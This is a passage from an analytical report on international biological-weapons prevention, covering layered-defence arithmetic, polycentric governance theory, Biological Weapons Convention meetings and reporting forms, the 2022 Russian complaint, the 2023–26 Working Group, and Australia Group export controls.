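Three mediocre layers together stop 79 percent of attempts, far more than the best of them stops alone. This is why specialists still want all the measures even though they accept that each one lets some attempts through.

The result depends heavily on independence. Imagine that in 30 percent of cases a single cause defeats all three layers at once. The attacker might be a trusted insider whose credentials satisfy everyone who checks them, or might work in a country where no agency enforces any of the rules. In the remaining 70 percent of cases the layers work as before. The share that gets through is now

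0.3 + (0.7 × 0.21) = 0.447, or about 45 percent.

The failure rate has more than doubled, although each layer does its ordinary job as well as before. Suppose governments add a fourth layer that normally stops half of the attempts that reach it. If the common cause defeats that layer too, about 37 percent of all attempts still get through, and adding more such layers can never bring the figure below 30 percent. If the fourth layer is immune to the common cause, the figure falls to about 22 percent. Governments therefore benefit more from layers that fail for different reasons. Verification by foreign inspectors could be such a layer, because they would not depend on the honesty of the government whose laboratories they visit.

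The calculation also assumes that the attacker must pass every layer, but real measures often cover separate routes. One might cover purchases from abroad, another theft from a laboratory, and a third orders of synthetic DNA. An attacker who needs only one route will choose the easiest, so if our three layers cover different routes, the relevant figure is the 30 percent that the weakest one stops. If a fourth route is unguarded, the three layers make no difference to an attacker who knows about it.

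The chance of stopping a state can be even lower. Its own officials issue the export licences, inspect the laboratories and decide whom to prosecute, so the layers it runs won't stop it if it wants a weapon. Other countries' export controls may still hinder it, but only while it needs to buy abroad.

With a 21 percent chance of success each time, someone who can make five independent attempts has about a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A company that turns away a suspicious customer blocks one attempt, but if it also tells the police, an arrest may prevent the next four. The lack of joint action that the ICRC complains about can therefore give an attacker more chances to succeed.

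These calculations leave out people the layers deter from trying at all, a group that could be large but that nobody can count. There are also no reliable figures for how many real attempts each layer would stop, so the calculations can show which arrangements are fragile but not how safe the world is.

### Harm to public health, and a web with nobody in charge

Some critics feared that the controls would do more harm than the weapons. When Martin Rees called in 2006 for restraint in risky science, Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, replied that worldwide surveillance and regulation would be "foolish and wicked". Anderson pointed out that the diseases that kill millions, such as HIV and influenza, come from nature. If Western universities refused to train Sudanese students in pathology, Sudan's health services would be weaker, and the next epidemic might spread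 down the Nile before anyone stopped it.

Feakes and colleagues, who recount the exchange, answer that the web is "not intended to block out all light" and that something should be done to make biological weapons less likely. This modest reply does not help the Sudanese students. A better reply is that several layers of the web benefit health directly. Disease surveillance, vaccines and safe laboratories are useful whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and Roberts noted that biological defences would benefit society even if no attack ever came. Anderson's objection therefore applies mainly to layers that work by refusing people knowledge or equipment. Those layers are certain to harm medicine, and governments have to weigh that harm against a gain in security that they cannot be sure of.

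Joining health and security more closely can make one layer of prevention interfere with another, a problem that advocates of synergy tend to say little about. Issues in Science and Technology supported more money for the WHO's disease monitoring but insisted on keeping it separate from checks on treaty compliance. WHO experts investigated unusual outbreaks only when the affected country invited them, and a government that took them for weapons inspectors might stop inviting them.

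The other worry is that people may neglect a responsibility they share with many others. In a 2016 statement the ICRC said that politicians, soldiers, scientists, doctors and the biotechnology industry share responsibility for strengthening the web. A laboratory manager could easily assume that customs officials were dealing with the problem, while they assumed the laboratory was. When something goes wrong, each can say that their own layer was never meant to be enough by itself.

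Defenders of the web reply that no single body could do all this work, because the people who fund, conduct and publish biological research, and those who sell its products, answer to different authorities. Theories of many-centred governance suggest these authorities can coordinate without another one above them. In 2006 the UN Secretary-General proposed a forum to bring together governments, industry, scientists and health officials. UN members endorsed the proposal, but the forum did not yet exist when Feakes and colleagues wrote about it in 2007.

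Novossiolova and colleagues say national governments must ensure that every element of the web works on their own territory. The ICRC's appeal also placed responsibility first on each state, then on everyone else. Laboratory managers and customs officers therefore answer to the same authority, their government. That leaves open who checks the government itself. In Pearson's original web, verifiable arms control was meant to do this.

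## Polycentric governance and regime complexes

Political scientists have two terms for arrangements in which many bodies work on one problem and none is in charge, and both seem to fit the web of prevention. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. In polycentric governance, many centres make decisions independently but take account of one another under some shared rules. The web is fairly clearly a regime complex. It is harder to say whether it is also polycentric, because that depends on how the bodies in its different layers deal with one another.

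### Towns, police forces and shared rules

In the 1950s American reformers complained that big metropolitan areas had too many separate governments. They called the result an "organized chaos" and wanted to merge the small units into one large one. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this ideal "Gargantua". They doubted that the existing pattern was chaotic and described it as polycentric, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Such centres might compete, sign contracts, cooperate or take their disputes to a central body. To the extent that they took one another into account in these ways, they could act coherently and be considered a system.

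Later fieldwork gave this idea some support. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) recalls comparing police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. She and her colleagues never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones nearby in direct services to citizens. In the 80 metropolitan areas covered by a further study, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people.

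Her husband Vincent Ostrom (1972), the first author of the 1961 article, admitted in *Polycentricity* that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected the general system of rules within which independent centres adjust to one another. He took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and added that laws never enforce themselves. He restated three conditions for a polycentric system to perform efficiently. The size of each unit should match the reach of the problem it handles, the units need ways to cooperate on joint work, and somebody must be able to settle conflicts between them.

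These conditions distinguish polycentric governance from decentralisation and fragmentation, which can resemble it. Police stations, for example, could be in the same places under all three. Policing is decentralised if a national chief lets local commanders plan their own patrols but can take that freedom back. It is polycentric if each town runs its own force, and the forces warn one another about suspects and answer to the same courts. It is fragmented if the forces never talk and a burglar can escape arrest by crossing the town line.

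### From one regime to a complex

Scholars of international relations started from the concept of a "regime". Stephen Krasner defined a regime in 1982, in a passage that Feakes and colleagues quote, as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which expectations converge in an area of world politics. The chemical weapons regime is an easy example, with one core treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and one organisation to run it.

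Many subjects are governed by several sets of rules at once. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) asked who owns plant genes and found that five sets of international rules addressed the question. These included a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. The rules overlapped, and governments had not agreed which should prevail in a conflict.

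Raustiala and Victor expected such complexes to develop differently from single regimes. Existing rules would constrain new ones. Governments would shop for the forum that suited them best, and contradictions would appear at the "joints" where one set of rules met another. Negotiators would often write broad language and leave officials to sort out the contradictions when they put the rules into practice.

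In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) place these arrangements on a scale from a single institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to scattered institutions with no core and few or no links. Regime complexes lie in between because they have connections but no overall design. Keohane and Victor think a complex can adapt faster than a single treaty and can fit its rules to different problems. They also insist on comparing the existing complex with a comprehensive treaty that governments would really accept.

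A defender of the web could say the same about biological weapons, since the practical alternative after 2001 was no protocol. But Keohane and Victor warn that a regime complex can produce gridlock or a race to the bottom. They would judge it by whether its parts fit together, whether anyone can hold the participants to account, and whether its rules are effective, clear, durable and consistent with the science.

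Biosecurity easily meets the definition of a regime complex. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, call it a "nascent" one and a "messy array" of treaties, organisations, networks and industry groups. *The International Governance of Bioweapons* lists the institutions involved and finds that many have some mandate related to misuse, but almost none has the main job of preventing the spread of biological weapons. The term is limited because regime analysis was built around states, as Feakes and colleagues observe, while much of the web consists of companies and scientists. The theory of polycentric governance covers them, but it also sets a higher standard.

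### How biosecurity measures up

*Polycentricity in Global Governance* (McGinnis, 2016) defines polycentric governance in three steps: structure, process and outcome. Biosecurity has many independent centres, so it meets the structural part of the definition, but the theory's conditions for success mostly concern process.

Elinor Ostrom's case for many centres of decision-making begins with local knowledge, and biosecurity benefits from this knowledge. A laboratory supervisor can often tell at once whether a colleague's order for a large fermenter makes sense, while a foreign official might need weeks to find out. But the supervisor's knowledge is no safeguard if the supervisor is part of the weapons programme.

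She also values experiment, because centres that try different policies can copy what works. Oberlin College in Ohio gave dormitory students feedback on their electricity use, along with education and incentives, and measured a 32 percent fall in use. Another college could copy that with some confidence. A government that tightens its rules on pathogens has no such figure, because attacks are so rare that a strict country and a lax one will probably both record none for years. Officials can still learn from substitute measures, such as the number of laboratory accidents or the time a health ministry takes to spot an outbreak.

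Regime complexes for weapons seem to adjust late and in jumps, mostly in response to shocks. Cerutti, in *Attributes, compliance and effectiveness of nested regimes*, a doctoral thesis on the biological weapons regime complex, finds that a crisis preceded almost every new institution. The anthrax letters preceded Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. The SARS epidemic of 2003 hastened a revision of the International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks.

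Almost every government accepts that biological weapons are forbidden, so the shared rule that Vincent Ostrom thought essential exists. But the regime lacks effective procedures for making collective decisions and settling conflicts. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention decide by consensus, and Patrick and Barton report that Russian and Iranian resistance kept the 2022 review conference from even a rudimentary agreement on verification measures. According to SIPRI, procedural deadlock also dominated the parties' 2025 meeting. Keohane and Victor describe a similar problem in the UN climate convention, which went for years without formal voting procedures because adopting them required unanimity and oil exporters refused. When a state is accused of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, a Security Council veto can block the complaint.

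Mutual monitoring is the weakest point, although public health has made some progress. Under the health regulations of 1969, the WHO could act only on information from the government of the affected country. Since the 2005 revision it can also use other sources, which makes an outbreak harder to hide. Countries may also ask for a joint external evaluation, in which domestic and foreign experts spend five days reviewing the country's ability to detect and handle disease. This comes close to the mutual monitoring Elinor Ostrom had in mind. But the country has to request the visit and approve the report, and the experts assess its readiness for an outbreak rather than its compliance with the weapons ban, so a cheating government could score as well as an honest one. Governments accepted more monitoring of disease in the 2005 text, but Cerutti notes that negotiators removed a draft article on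 sharing information about suspected deliberate releases.

Polycentric systems are also prone to free riding. Elinor Ostrom is more hopeful about this than most economists, partly because cutting emissions often has local benefits, such as lower bills for a family that insulates its house. Some biosecurity measures also benefit those who take them. A laboratory that handles pathogens carefully, for example, protects its own staff. But a firm that turns away a suspicious customer loses the sale, and the benefit goes mainly to strangers, so theory predicts that some firms and governments will do too little.

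Free riding does more harm in biosecurity than in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions normally lowers the total even if its neighbour does nothing, but a determined buyer can get around one country's pathogen controls by going to a neighbour that has none. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, warns that uneven adherence to Resolution 1540 creates "fault lines" in oversight. Elinor Ostrom's argument that small efforts add up therefore applies only partly to biosecurity.

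Forum shopping has apparently done less damage. Cerutti concludes that it does not seem to have undermined the biological weapons regime, but also finds overlap, redundancy and a need for much more coordination. Governments have moved business between forums. The parties to the Convention never agreed on a common list of sensitive agents and equipment, so a group of states drew one up in the Australia Group, an informal club that coordinates export controls. Many non-members now use the list. Moving to another forum raised the standard in this case, and this is some of the best evidence that the centres take account of one another. However, it also meant that a club wrote rules affecting many countries outside it.

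When international rules conflict, security does not always decide which one prevails. The Convention on Biological Diversity asks its parties to give developing countries access to relevant technology on fair and most favourable terms, which fits well with the exchange promised in Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. But where the technology is patented, the biodiversity convention also requires respect for intellectual property. A country that breaches the TRIPS agreement risks trade sanctions, while no country is sanctioned for failing to share technology under Article X. Cerutti thinks governments are likely to follow the patent rules because those rules are enforced, whatever the effect on vaccines or on trust between rich and poor countries.

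Judged condition by condition, "polycentric" fairly describes parts of the web, especially disease surveillance and the spread of common export lists. The web as a whole is a patchwork, and calling it "polycentric" is too generous because the word, unlike "web" or "network", implies that the elements watch and correct one another. Someone who believed that might see less need for inspectors.

### When a participant is hiding

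Elinor Ostrom's research began with people who could monitor one another. In *Beyond Markets and States*, she recalls that her formative work was on private and public water producers in California. Producers who share an underground basin can measure its level and meter each other's pumps. In her account, people make sacrifices for the common good when they believe that most others are complying, and they build that belief by observing behaviour and earning reputations. A secret weapons programme defeats this process because a government that cheats looks like one that complies, and honest governments cannot easily prove that they are complying.

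This is a serious objection to relying on the theory here, and the fact that cooperation sometimes succeeds in other fields does not answer it. The best reply is that many other people can still see parts of a programme that is hidden from rival governments. The programme has to buy equipment, recruit scientists and perhaps send some of them abroad to train. Its staff may stop publishing or fall ill. A web with many centres offers more places to notice these signs than a single inspectorate would.

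The value of having many observers depends on whether they share what they see. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customs service, an equipment supplier, a journal editor, a foreign university and a health agency each have an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a different oddity about a programme. The chance that at least one of them notices something is 83 percent. But a single oddity usually has an innocent explanation, so suppose it takes two to justify an accusation. The chance of reaching two is 47 percent if the five pool their observations, and zero if each keeps its observation to itself, because no observer has more than one.

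The reply therefore works only if the web's members talk to one another, and Cerutti finds that they do so too little. National intelligence agencies do combine clues, but other governments cannot check their conclusions. The United States, for example, says that Russia and North Korea have secret offensive programmes, and no neutral body has the power to inspect either country.

Elinor Ostrom wrote that polycentric systems are "not a panacea", gave larger units the job of dealing with members who fail to contribute, and called a global climate treaty a vital missing step. She objected to waiting for the treaty, but never claimed that local efforts made it unnecessary. Patrick and Barton propose that a coalition of willing states should, in the meantime, gather evidence on biological weapons and penalise those responsible, as forty states and the European Union agreed to do for chemical weapons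 in 2018. Such a coalition could start work without Russia's consent, but it would have no right to enter a Russian laboratory, and governments outside it might not believe its findings.

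## The Convention's own meetings, declarations and support unit

The parties to the Convention meet in Geneva every year, where they can raise suspicions and plan joint work. They also send one another forms about their laboratories and share a secretariat of a few people. None of this gives anyone the right to enter a laboratory, and critics consider it little more than talk.

### Meetings in place of an organisation

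Article XII of the Convention called for one conference, five years after the treaty took effect, to review how it was working. The parties have held another roughly every five years since. These review conferences are the nearest thing the Convention has to a governing body. The parties use them to agree by consensus on how to interpret the articles and what work to do next, so one government can block a decision until the next conference. In 2016 the parties could not agree on a programme of work. They left it to the following year's annual meeting, where they agreed on one, according to CBW Events.

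The annual meetings began in 2003, after the protocol talks had collapsed. At first there were two each year. The *Draft Report of the Meeting of Experts* (BWC Meeting of Experts, 2007) describes a typical year, in which experts met for five days in August and government delegates met for five days in December. Since 2023 the December meeting has lasted three days and dealt mainly with money, organisation and recruiting new members.

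The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also meet every year, but the OPCW acts for them between meetings. It has a Director-General, who drafts the budget, and an Executive Council, which reviews it before the members vote. If a worrying report about a chemical plant arrives in March, the council can discuss it that month. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government worried about a vaccine plant can approach the other government privately, request a special consultative meeting or wait for the annual meeting in December.

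Waiting until December may not help. On 15 December 2025, 119 delegations arrived for that year's meeting, and Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years. The chair suspended the session for consultations that were meant to last 20 minutes but took 90. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the meeting then closed the same day without discussing anything of substance. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. Governments submitted their planned speeches in writing. The meeting's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure.

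The secretariat is the Implementation Support Unit, which the parties created at the 2006 review conference and housed in the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. It organises the meetings, collects and circulates the yearly forms, encourages more states to join and matches governments that need help with those offering it. It has no mandate to check the forms or judge whether a state is complying. The unit has four staff, compared with roughly 500 at the OPCW. In February 2026 delegates agreed on a paragraph that would enlarge the unit but left the number of new posts blank.

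Much of the practical work depends on donors. UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention* puts the EU's contributions since 2006 at more than €14 million, mostly for training and similar help in developing countries. That is large compared with the Convention's yearly budget of just over $2.1 million, but donors choose what they pay for and can stop paying.

### What the yearly forms ask, and who reads them

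The parties agreed on confidence-building measures in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's biology. Experts designed the forms the next year, and the 1991 review conference expanded them. Apart from small changes in 2011, including the removal of Form D, governments still fill in the 1991 version. There are six forms:

- Form A covers laboratories with the highest level of containment and national biodefence research.
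- Form B covers unusual outbreaks of disease.
- Form C asks about the publication of research.
- Form E asks about laws and regulations, including export rules.
- Form F covers past offensive and defensive programmes, going back to 1946.
- Form G lists plants that make vaccines.

Governments should file their forms by 15 April each year, covering the previous calendar year. Review conferences have urged every party to do so, but the treaty does not mention the forms, and a government that ignores them faces no penalty.

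More parties are filing reports. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit and was lead author on the 2007 introduction to *A Web of Prevention*, gave delegates the figures in August 2025, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). A record 113 parties, about six in ten, filed in 2024. By mid-August 2025, 102 reports had come in for the year, 14 more than at the same point in 2024. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. About 35 percent of the 2025 reports were public, and only other parties could read the rest.

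Fewer governments read the forms than file them. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled about 60 officials who act as national contact points. Of those who answered, 29 percent never looked at other countries' reports, 30 percent hardly ever did, and only 7 percent looked regularly. The sample was not representative, but handling the forms is part of these officials' job, so interest elsewhere in their governments is probably even lower. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list lack of analysis, low participation, restricted access and doubts about accuracy among the reasons the forms have achieved less than they might.

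Some inaccuracies are unintentional. Feakes told delegates that in many countries the official who compiles the report has no legal power to demand information from other ministries. A laboratory may therefore be missing from a report because the health ministry didn't reply to a request. Some of these officials are also new to the work. In the workshop poll, 42 percent had been doing it for only one or two years.

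Filing a report is also poor evidence of good behaviour. If 5 of 100 governments had secret weapons programmes, and 60 percent of both the honest governments and the cheats filed, cheats would make up 5 percent of those that filed and 5 percent of those that didn't. Knowing who filed would not help an outsider identify the cheats. In practice, a careful cheat may be more likely to file than a poor country with no high-containment laboratory and one overworked official.

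The contents can be more useful if somebody compares them with other information. Suppose a government lists two high-containment laboratories, and its scientists then publish experiments that must have taken place in a third. Another party can ask about that third laboratory, and a specific question is harder to dismiss than a general accusation. Honest governments benefit too, because they can point to what they reported years before anyone accused them. But the party that asks has to rely on the answer it gets. Feakes himself told delegates that the measures are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", using "declarations" in the arms-control sense of statements that inspectors can check.

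### Russia's complaint of 2022

The Convention's procedures for handling suspected violations had their hardest recent test after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had paid for work at dozens of Ukrainian laboratories and health facilities, under a programme that began as an effort to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. The US and Ukrainian governments said the work was for public health and safety. In March, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

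That June Russia asked for a consultative meeting under Article V, and delegates met in Geneva in September. Russia presented documents and questions, and the United States and Ukraine replied. Most of the governments that took a side rejected the charges, while a few supported Russia. The final report recorded no consensus on whether the replies had settled the matter. Cuba's 1997 complaint had ended much the same way, with the chairman reporting that no definitive conclusion was possible.

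Russia then became the first party to use Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of its fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the resolution, and the United States, Britain and France voted against it. The other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the vetoes.

Ukraine won other governments' support in the vote but no finding in its favour, so I don't think the vote proves that the Convention's procedures protected it from a false charge. A commission of Council members would have included both the accuser and one of the accused, and many governments would have dismissed whatever it reported. Standing inspectors with an agreed method could have visited the laboratories, at least those away from the fighting, and published what they saw. Without such inspectors,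 Russia could keep repeating the charge without consequence.

 The dispute has also reached the yearly forms, since Russia has proposed that they cover military laboratories overseas.

### The Working Group of 2023–26

The review conference that opened a few weeks after the Security Council vote achieved more than most observers expected. It created a Working Group to strengthen the Convention and gave it 60 days of substantive talks over four years. The group was to cover seven subjects: cooperation under Article X, developments in science, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for victims of an attack, and the Convention's organisation and finances. It also had to recommend how to set up two permanent mechanisms.

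One mechanism would supply scientific advice. Under the draft, a large Review Group would discuss new developments and report to the parties every year. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would work alongside it, and temporary groups could study particular topics. Delegates agreed that the experts should act as individuals and not as representatives of their governments, but disagreed about how independent they should be. Some wanted the experts to report by consensus, although many of them would have accepted a report setting out both sides of a disagreement. A strict consensus rule would let one expert suppress an unwelcome finding, which would defeat much of the mechanism's purpose.

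The other mechanism would organise cooperation and assistance, with a steering group, a wider advisory group and a fund. Developing countries have waited a long time for such a mechanism, and some delegates insist on equal prominence for the two mechanisms. India pointed out that negotiators had first planned to finance the fund from compulsory contributions but switched to voluntary ones in search of consensus. In August 2026 the United States objected to taking money from donors that are not parties to the Convention. Excluding them would shut out the EU, and the Netherlands warned that it would then be unlikely to contribute.

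On verification, delegations disagree over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which the parties accepted in 2022. Some say that no effective verification system could be voluntary, while others think a binding core could have voluntary additions. These positions differ little in substance, but governments remember the collapse of the protocol talks in 2001 and treat the wording as a sign of whether a new protocol is coming. At the end of the August session, a Dutch facilitator drew on the prohibitions in Article I to propose a compromise on what a future verification group might discuss, and delegates accepted almost all of it.

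The dispute between exporting and importing countries over refused exports is probably the hardest subject. CBW Events notes that delegates have spent much time on it at every review conference and have never found a text that satisfies everyone. In August they agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had said, but they left one of its two sub-paragraphs open.

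By amount of text, the group nearly finished. In December 2025 delegates had agreed on about half of the draft, according to CBW Events (2025). The share rose to 75 percent by the end of February's session and 93.5 percent after August, counting passages agreed formally or informally. These figures overstate the progress, because agreement on a paragraph is binding only if delegates later accept the whole draft. Delegates had also put off some of the most divisive questions, such as how much the annual meetings may decide and where consensus should apply.

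CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, despite broad support from the others. But its daily reports show that the United States was also alone on some points, including the fund and the wording on fair geographical and gender representation among the scientific experts. The United States also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China supports.

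Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He did not expect governments to try again. The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026 with five days to finish the report. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, Secretary-General Guterres asked delegates in a video message to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money. The annual meeting of 14–16 December was to choose dates for the 2027 review conference, which would have to adopt the recommendations.

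Even full success would leave verification at an early stage, because the draft only provides for another group to discuss it. The Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wanted the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect at once because he feared governments might otherwise have to wait for the next one in 2032.

### Whether the meetings do more than talk

There is plenty of evidence that they don't. In August 2026, with nine working days left, delegates discovered that a 2011 request for "biannual" reports on cooperation could mean twice a year or every second year, though only the English version was ambiguous. Guthrie nearly gave one of his February reports a title about arguing over phrasing while biological threats develop. He attributes part of the delay to governments repeating old positions out of habit.

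The meetings of the early 2000s are better evidence that talking is useful. In 2003 the parties discussed national criminal laws and the security of dangerous microbes, in 2004 disease surveillance and the investigation of suspicious outbreaks, and in 2005 codes of conduct for scientists. These subjects correspond closely to layers of the web, and the meetings brought health officials, police and scientists into a forum previously attended mostly by diplomats. The support unit has continued this work. Between 2022 and August 2025 it ran 55 training events on the yearly forms, for 1,888 people from 145 parties.

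It is hard to say how much safer this made anyone. In the same years, Resolution 1540 was leading governments to pass new laws, and the SARS epidemic pushed them to improve disease surveillance regardless of the talks in Geneva. The meetings cost little and probably brought a modest benefit by helping officials learn from one another and find the right person to call.

The events of 2022 give some support to the claim that the meetings keep a norm alive. Russia accused the United States of breaking the ban, and the United States denied it, but neither government argued that it was entitled to biological weapons. Regular meetings oblige governments to restate that position in public, which may help an official who objects to a secret project at home. It would be a mistake to rely on this too much, because the Soviet Union took part in the review conferences of 1980 and 1986 while running its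 own weapons programme.

The links between different parts of the web look more vulnerable than the norm against biological weapons. The WHO, the UN's food agency and the IAEA all applied to observe the December 2025 meeting, and thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended. Russia objects to letting observers address the parties, so its procedural campaign shuts out people who connect the Convention to the rest of the web.

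A few delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice, since governments could use it to organise scientific advice and investigations of alleged use. Because the Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, negotiators would not have to struggle to balance two mechanisms. But many developing countries value the Convention largely for its promise of cooperation, and they would have less reason to take part in a forum without that promise.

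## Export controls and Resolution 1540

Article III of the Convention forbids governments to help anyone else acquire biological weapons. It does not specify which shipments customs officers should stop, and the yearly meetings in Geneva have never settled the question. Two arrangements outside the Convention deal with it. The Australia Group, an informal group of 42 countries and the European Union, agrees on lists of goods that should need an export licence. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to control such exports and to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups.

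### How the Australia Group works

The Australia Group began as a response to chemical weapons. According to Brockmann's *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), UN investigators looking into the use of poison gas in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s found that chemicals and equipment had come from several Western countries. Australia proposed a meeting of countries that already had voluntary export controls, and they met in Brussels in June 1985. Sharma (2026), writing for an Indian defence institute, says the group extended its controls to biological agents after UN inspectors found evidence of Iraq's biological programme, which had also bought supplies abroad. Brockmann dates that decision to 1991.

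The Australia Group has no treaty, so its decisions have legal force in a country only when the government writes them into its own rules. Members decide by consensus, mostly at a yearly meeting in Paris, and Australia provides the permanent chair and a small secretariat. Licensing officials meet separately to revise the lists, customs officers and prosecutors compare cases, and another meeting covers particular countries and what they are trying to buy.

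Fifteen states took part at the start, and 30 by 1996. Since 2007 only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined. An applicant must belong to both the biological and the chemical conventions, and must make, export or tranship the goods on the lists. It also needs a working licensing system and penalties that it is willing to enforce. Every existing member has to agree to its admission.

Three of the five common lists concern biology. They cover equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The lists are public, so any government can copy them and any company can see what it needs a licence to sell.

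### One order for a fermenter

Suppose a vaccine company in a country outside the group orders a 500-litre fermenter from a manufacturer in Germany, which is a member.

1. The manufacturer looks at the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025). The list covers fermenters of 20 litres or more, so the manufacturer has to apply for a licence.
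2. German officials ask whether the stated purpose makes sense. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) give them a list of factors, including the buyer's record, any brokers involved, what is known about biological work in the buyer's country, and how good that country's own export controls are.
3. They check for earlier refusals. If Japan has already refused to sell a similar fermenter to the same company, Germany may approve the sale only after consulting Japan. Members call this the "no undercut" policy. It gives Japan a hearing but no veto.
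4. They consider where the fermenter might go next. Germany must be satisfied that the buyer will not re-export it, or that the buyer's government would apply the same guidelines to a re-export, or that nobody will pass it on without German consent.
5. Germany decides alone. The guidelines call for a refusal if officials judge that the fermenter is meant for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion.
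6. If Germany refuses, it notifies the other members in confidence. A French manufacturer that receives the same order a month later will have to wait while Paris talks to Berlin. A manufacturer in a country outside the group will not.

A ten-litre fermenter would not be on the list, but the guidelines include a catch-all clause for unlisted items. The government can require a licence for such an item by telling the exporter that it may be intended for weapons, and an exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it. The group also wants governments to alert manufacturers to combined orders of small fermenters.

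The catch-all clause makes the lists much less rigid, but the "no undercut" policy does not apply to refusals under it. Members are only encouraged to share information about these refusals. If Germany stops an unlisted item because of a tip from its intelligence service, another member could sell the same thing to the same buyer without consulting anyone. This gap is odd because a second exporter is least likely to notice a problem on its own when the item is unlisted.

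The procedure also depends on what officials know on the day of the sale. The guidelines don't require anyone to visit the vaccine plant afterwards. A company might buy its fermenter in good faith and be told by its government three years later to use it for something else.

### DNA machines and AI

The members revise the lists often, and the entry for DNA synthesisers, machines that build strands of DNA to order, shows how the controls are widening. A laboratory that owns one has less need to order DNA from a commercial supplier that would screen the request. An earlier version of the Australia Group list controlled only machines that could make strands longer than 1,500 letters of genetic code with an error rate below 5 percent. The October 2025 version starts at 500 letters and has no error-rate condition, so it also covers less capable machines. The current list of human and animal pathogens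 from the Australia Group (2026) also covers some of their genetic material, including material made chemically in a laboratory.

An agreement in Paris does not change what a company may ship until national regulators act. In May 2021 the members decided to control certain software for DNA synthesisers, and the United States published its rule that October, according to Visual Compliance (2021), a vendor of export-compliance tools. Other decisions have taken up to 22 months. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put into effect decisions from four meetings, the first held in Rome in February 2023. During such a gap, an exporter in one member country may need a licence for something that an exporter in another can ship without one.

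The group's work on artificial intelligence has so far been mostly discussion. After its July 2025 meeting, the Australia Group (2025) reported that participants had discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". The Australia Group (2026) used the same words in its statement of 12 June 2026. Neither statement announces a control on AI models. The existing software entry covers programs designed for the listed DNA machines and exempts software in the public domain. A general AI model that helps a biologist design a protein therefore seems to fall outside the equipment list, and a model that anyone can download almost certainly does.

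Brockmann attributes such delays partly to the need for a technical threshold in each list entry, which is hard to choose while the technology is still changing. Governments also worry about losing research partners and sales. Many prefer to rely on warnings to industry and on the catch-all clause until they understand a technology better. That is sensible for machines, because a seller of laboratory equipment usually knows who the customer is. It is less reassuring for software and know-how that people send by email, since there may be no shipment for a customs officer to see and the sender may not realise that the message counts as an export.

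### What is known about the effect

Nobody outside the Australia Group can say how many weapons programmes its controls have stopped or slowed, and its members may not know either. In 2002 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the group and three similar bodies for missiles, nuclear goods and conventional arms. It found that they often lacked the basic information needed to judge whether their actions were working. The United States had failed to report 27 refusals of licences for goods on the group's lists, and the "no undercut" policy cannot apply to a refusal that other members haven't heard about.

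According to Boese, in *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*, the same audit also recorded that specialists inside and outside government believed the four bodies had set useful standards and kept dangerous goods from troublesome governments. They may well be right, but this is expert opinion rather than a measurement, and the audit is more than twenty years old. Members may report refusals much more reliably now, but outsiders cannot check because refusals are still confidential.

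The evidence that the lists have spread is stronger. Many countries introduced export controls after 2004, and Brockmann finds that most of them use some version of the Australia Group's lists, often by adopting the European Union's combined list of dual-use goods. A purchasing agent for a weapons programme probably faces export checks in many more countries today than in 1985. A government that wants large specialised equipment therefore has fewer places to buy it, but a small group that needs only ordinary laboratory goods may never deal with a licensing officer.

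### The quarrel over refused exports

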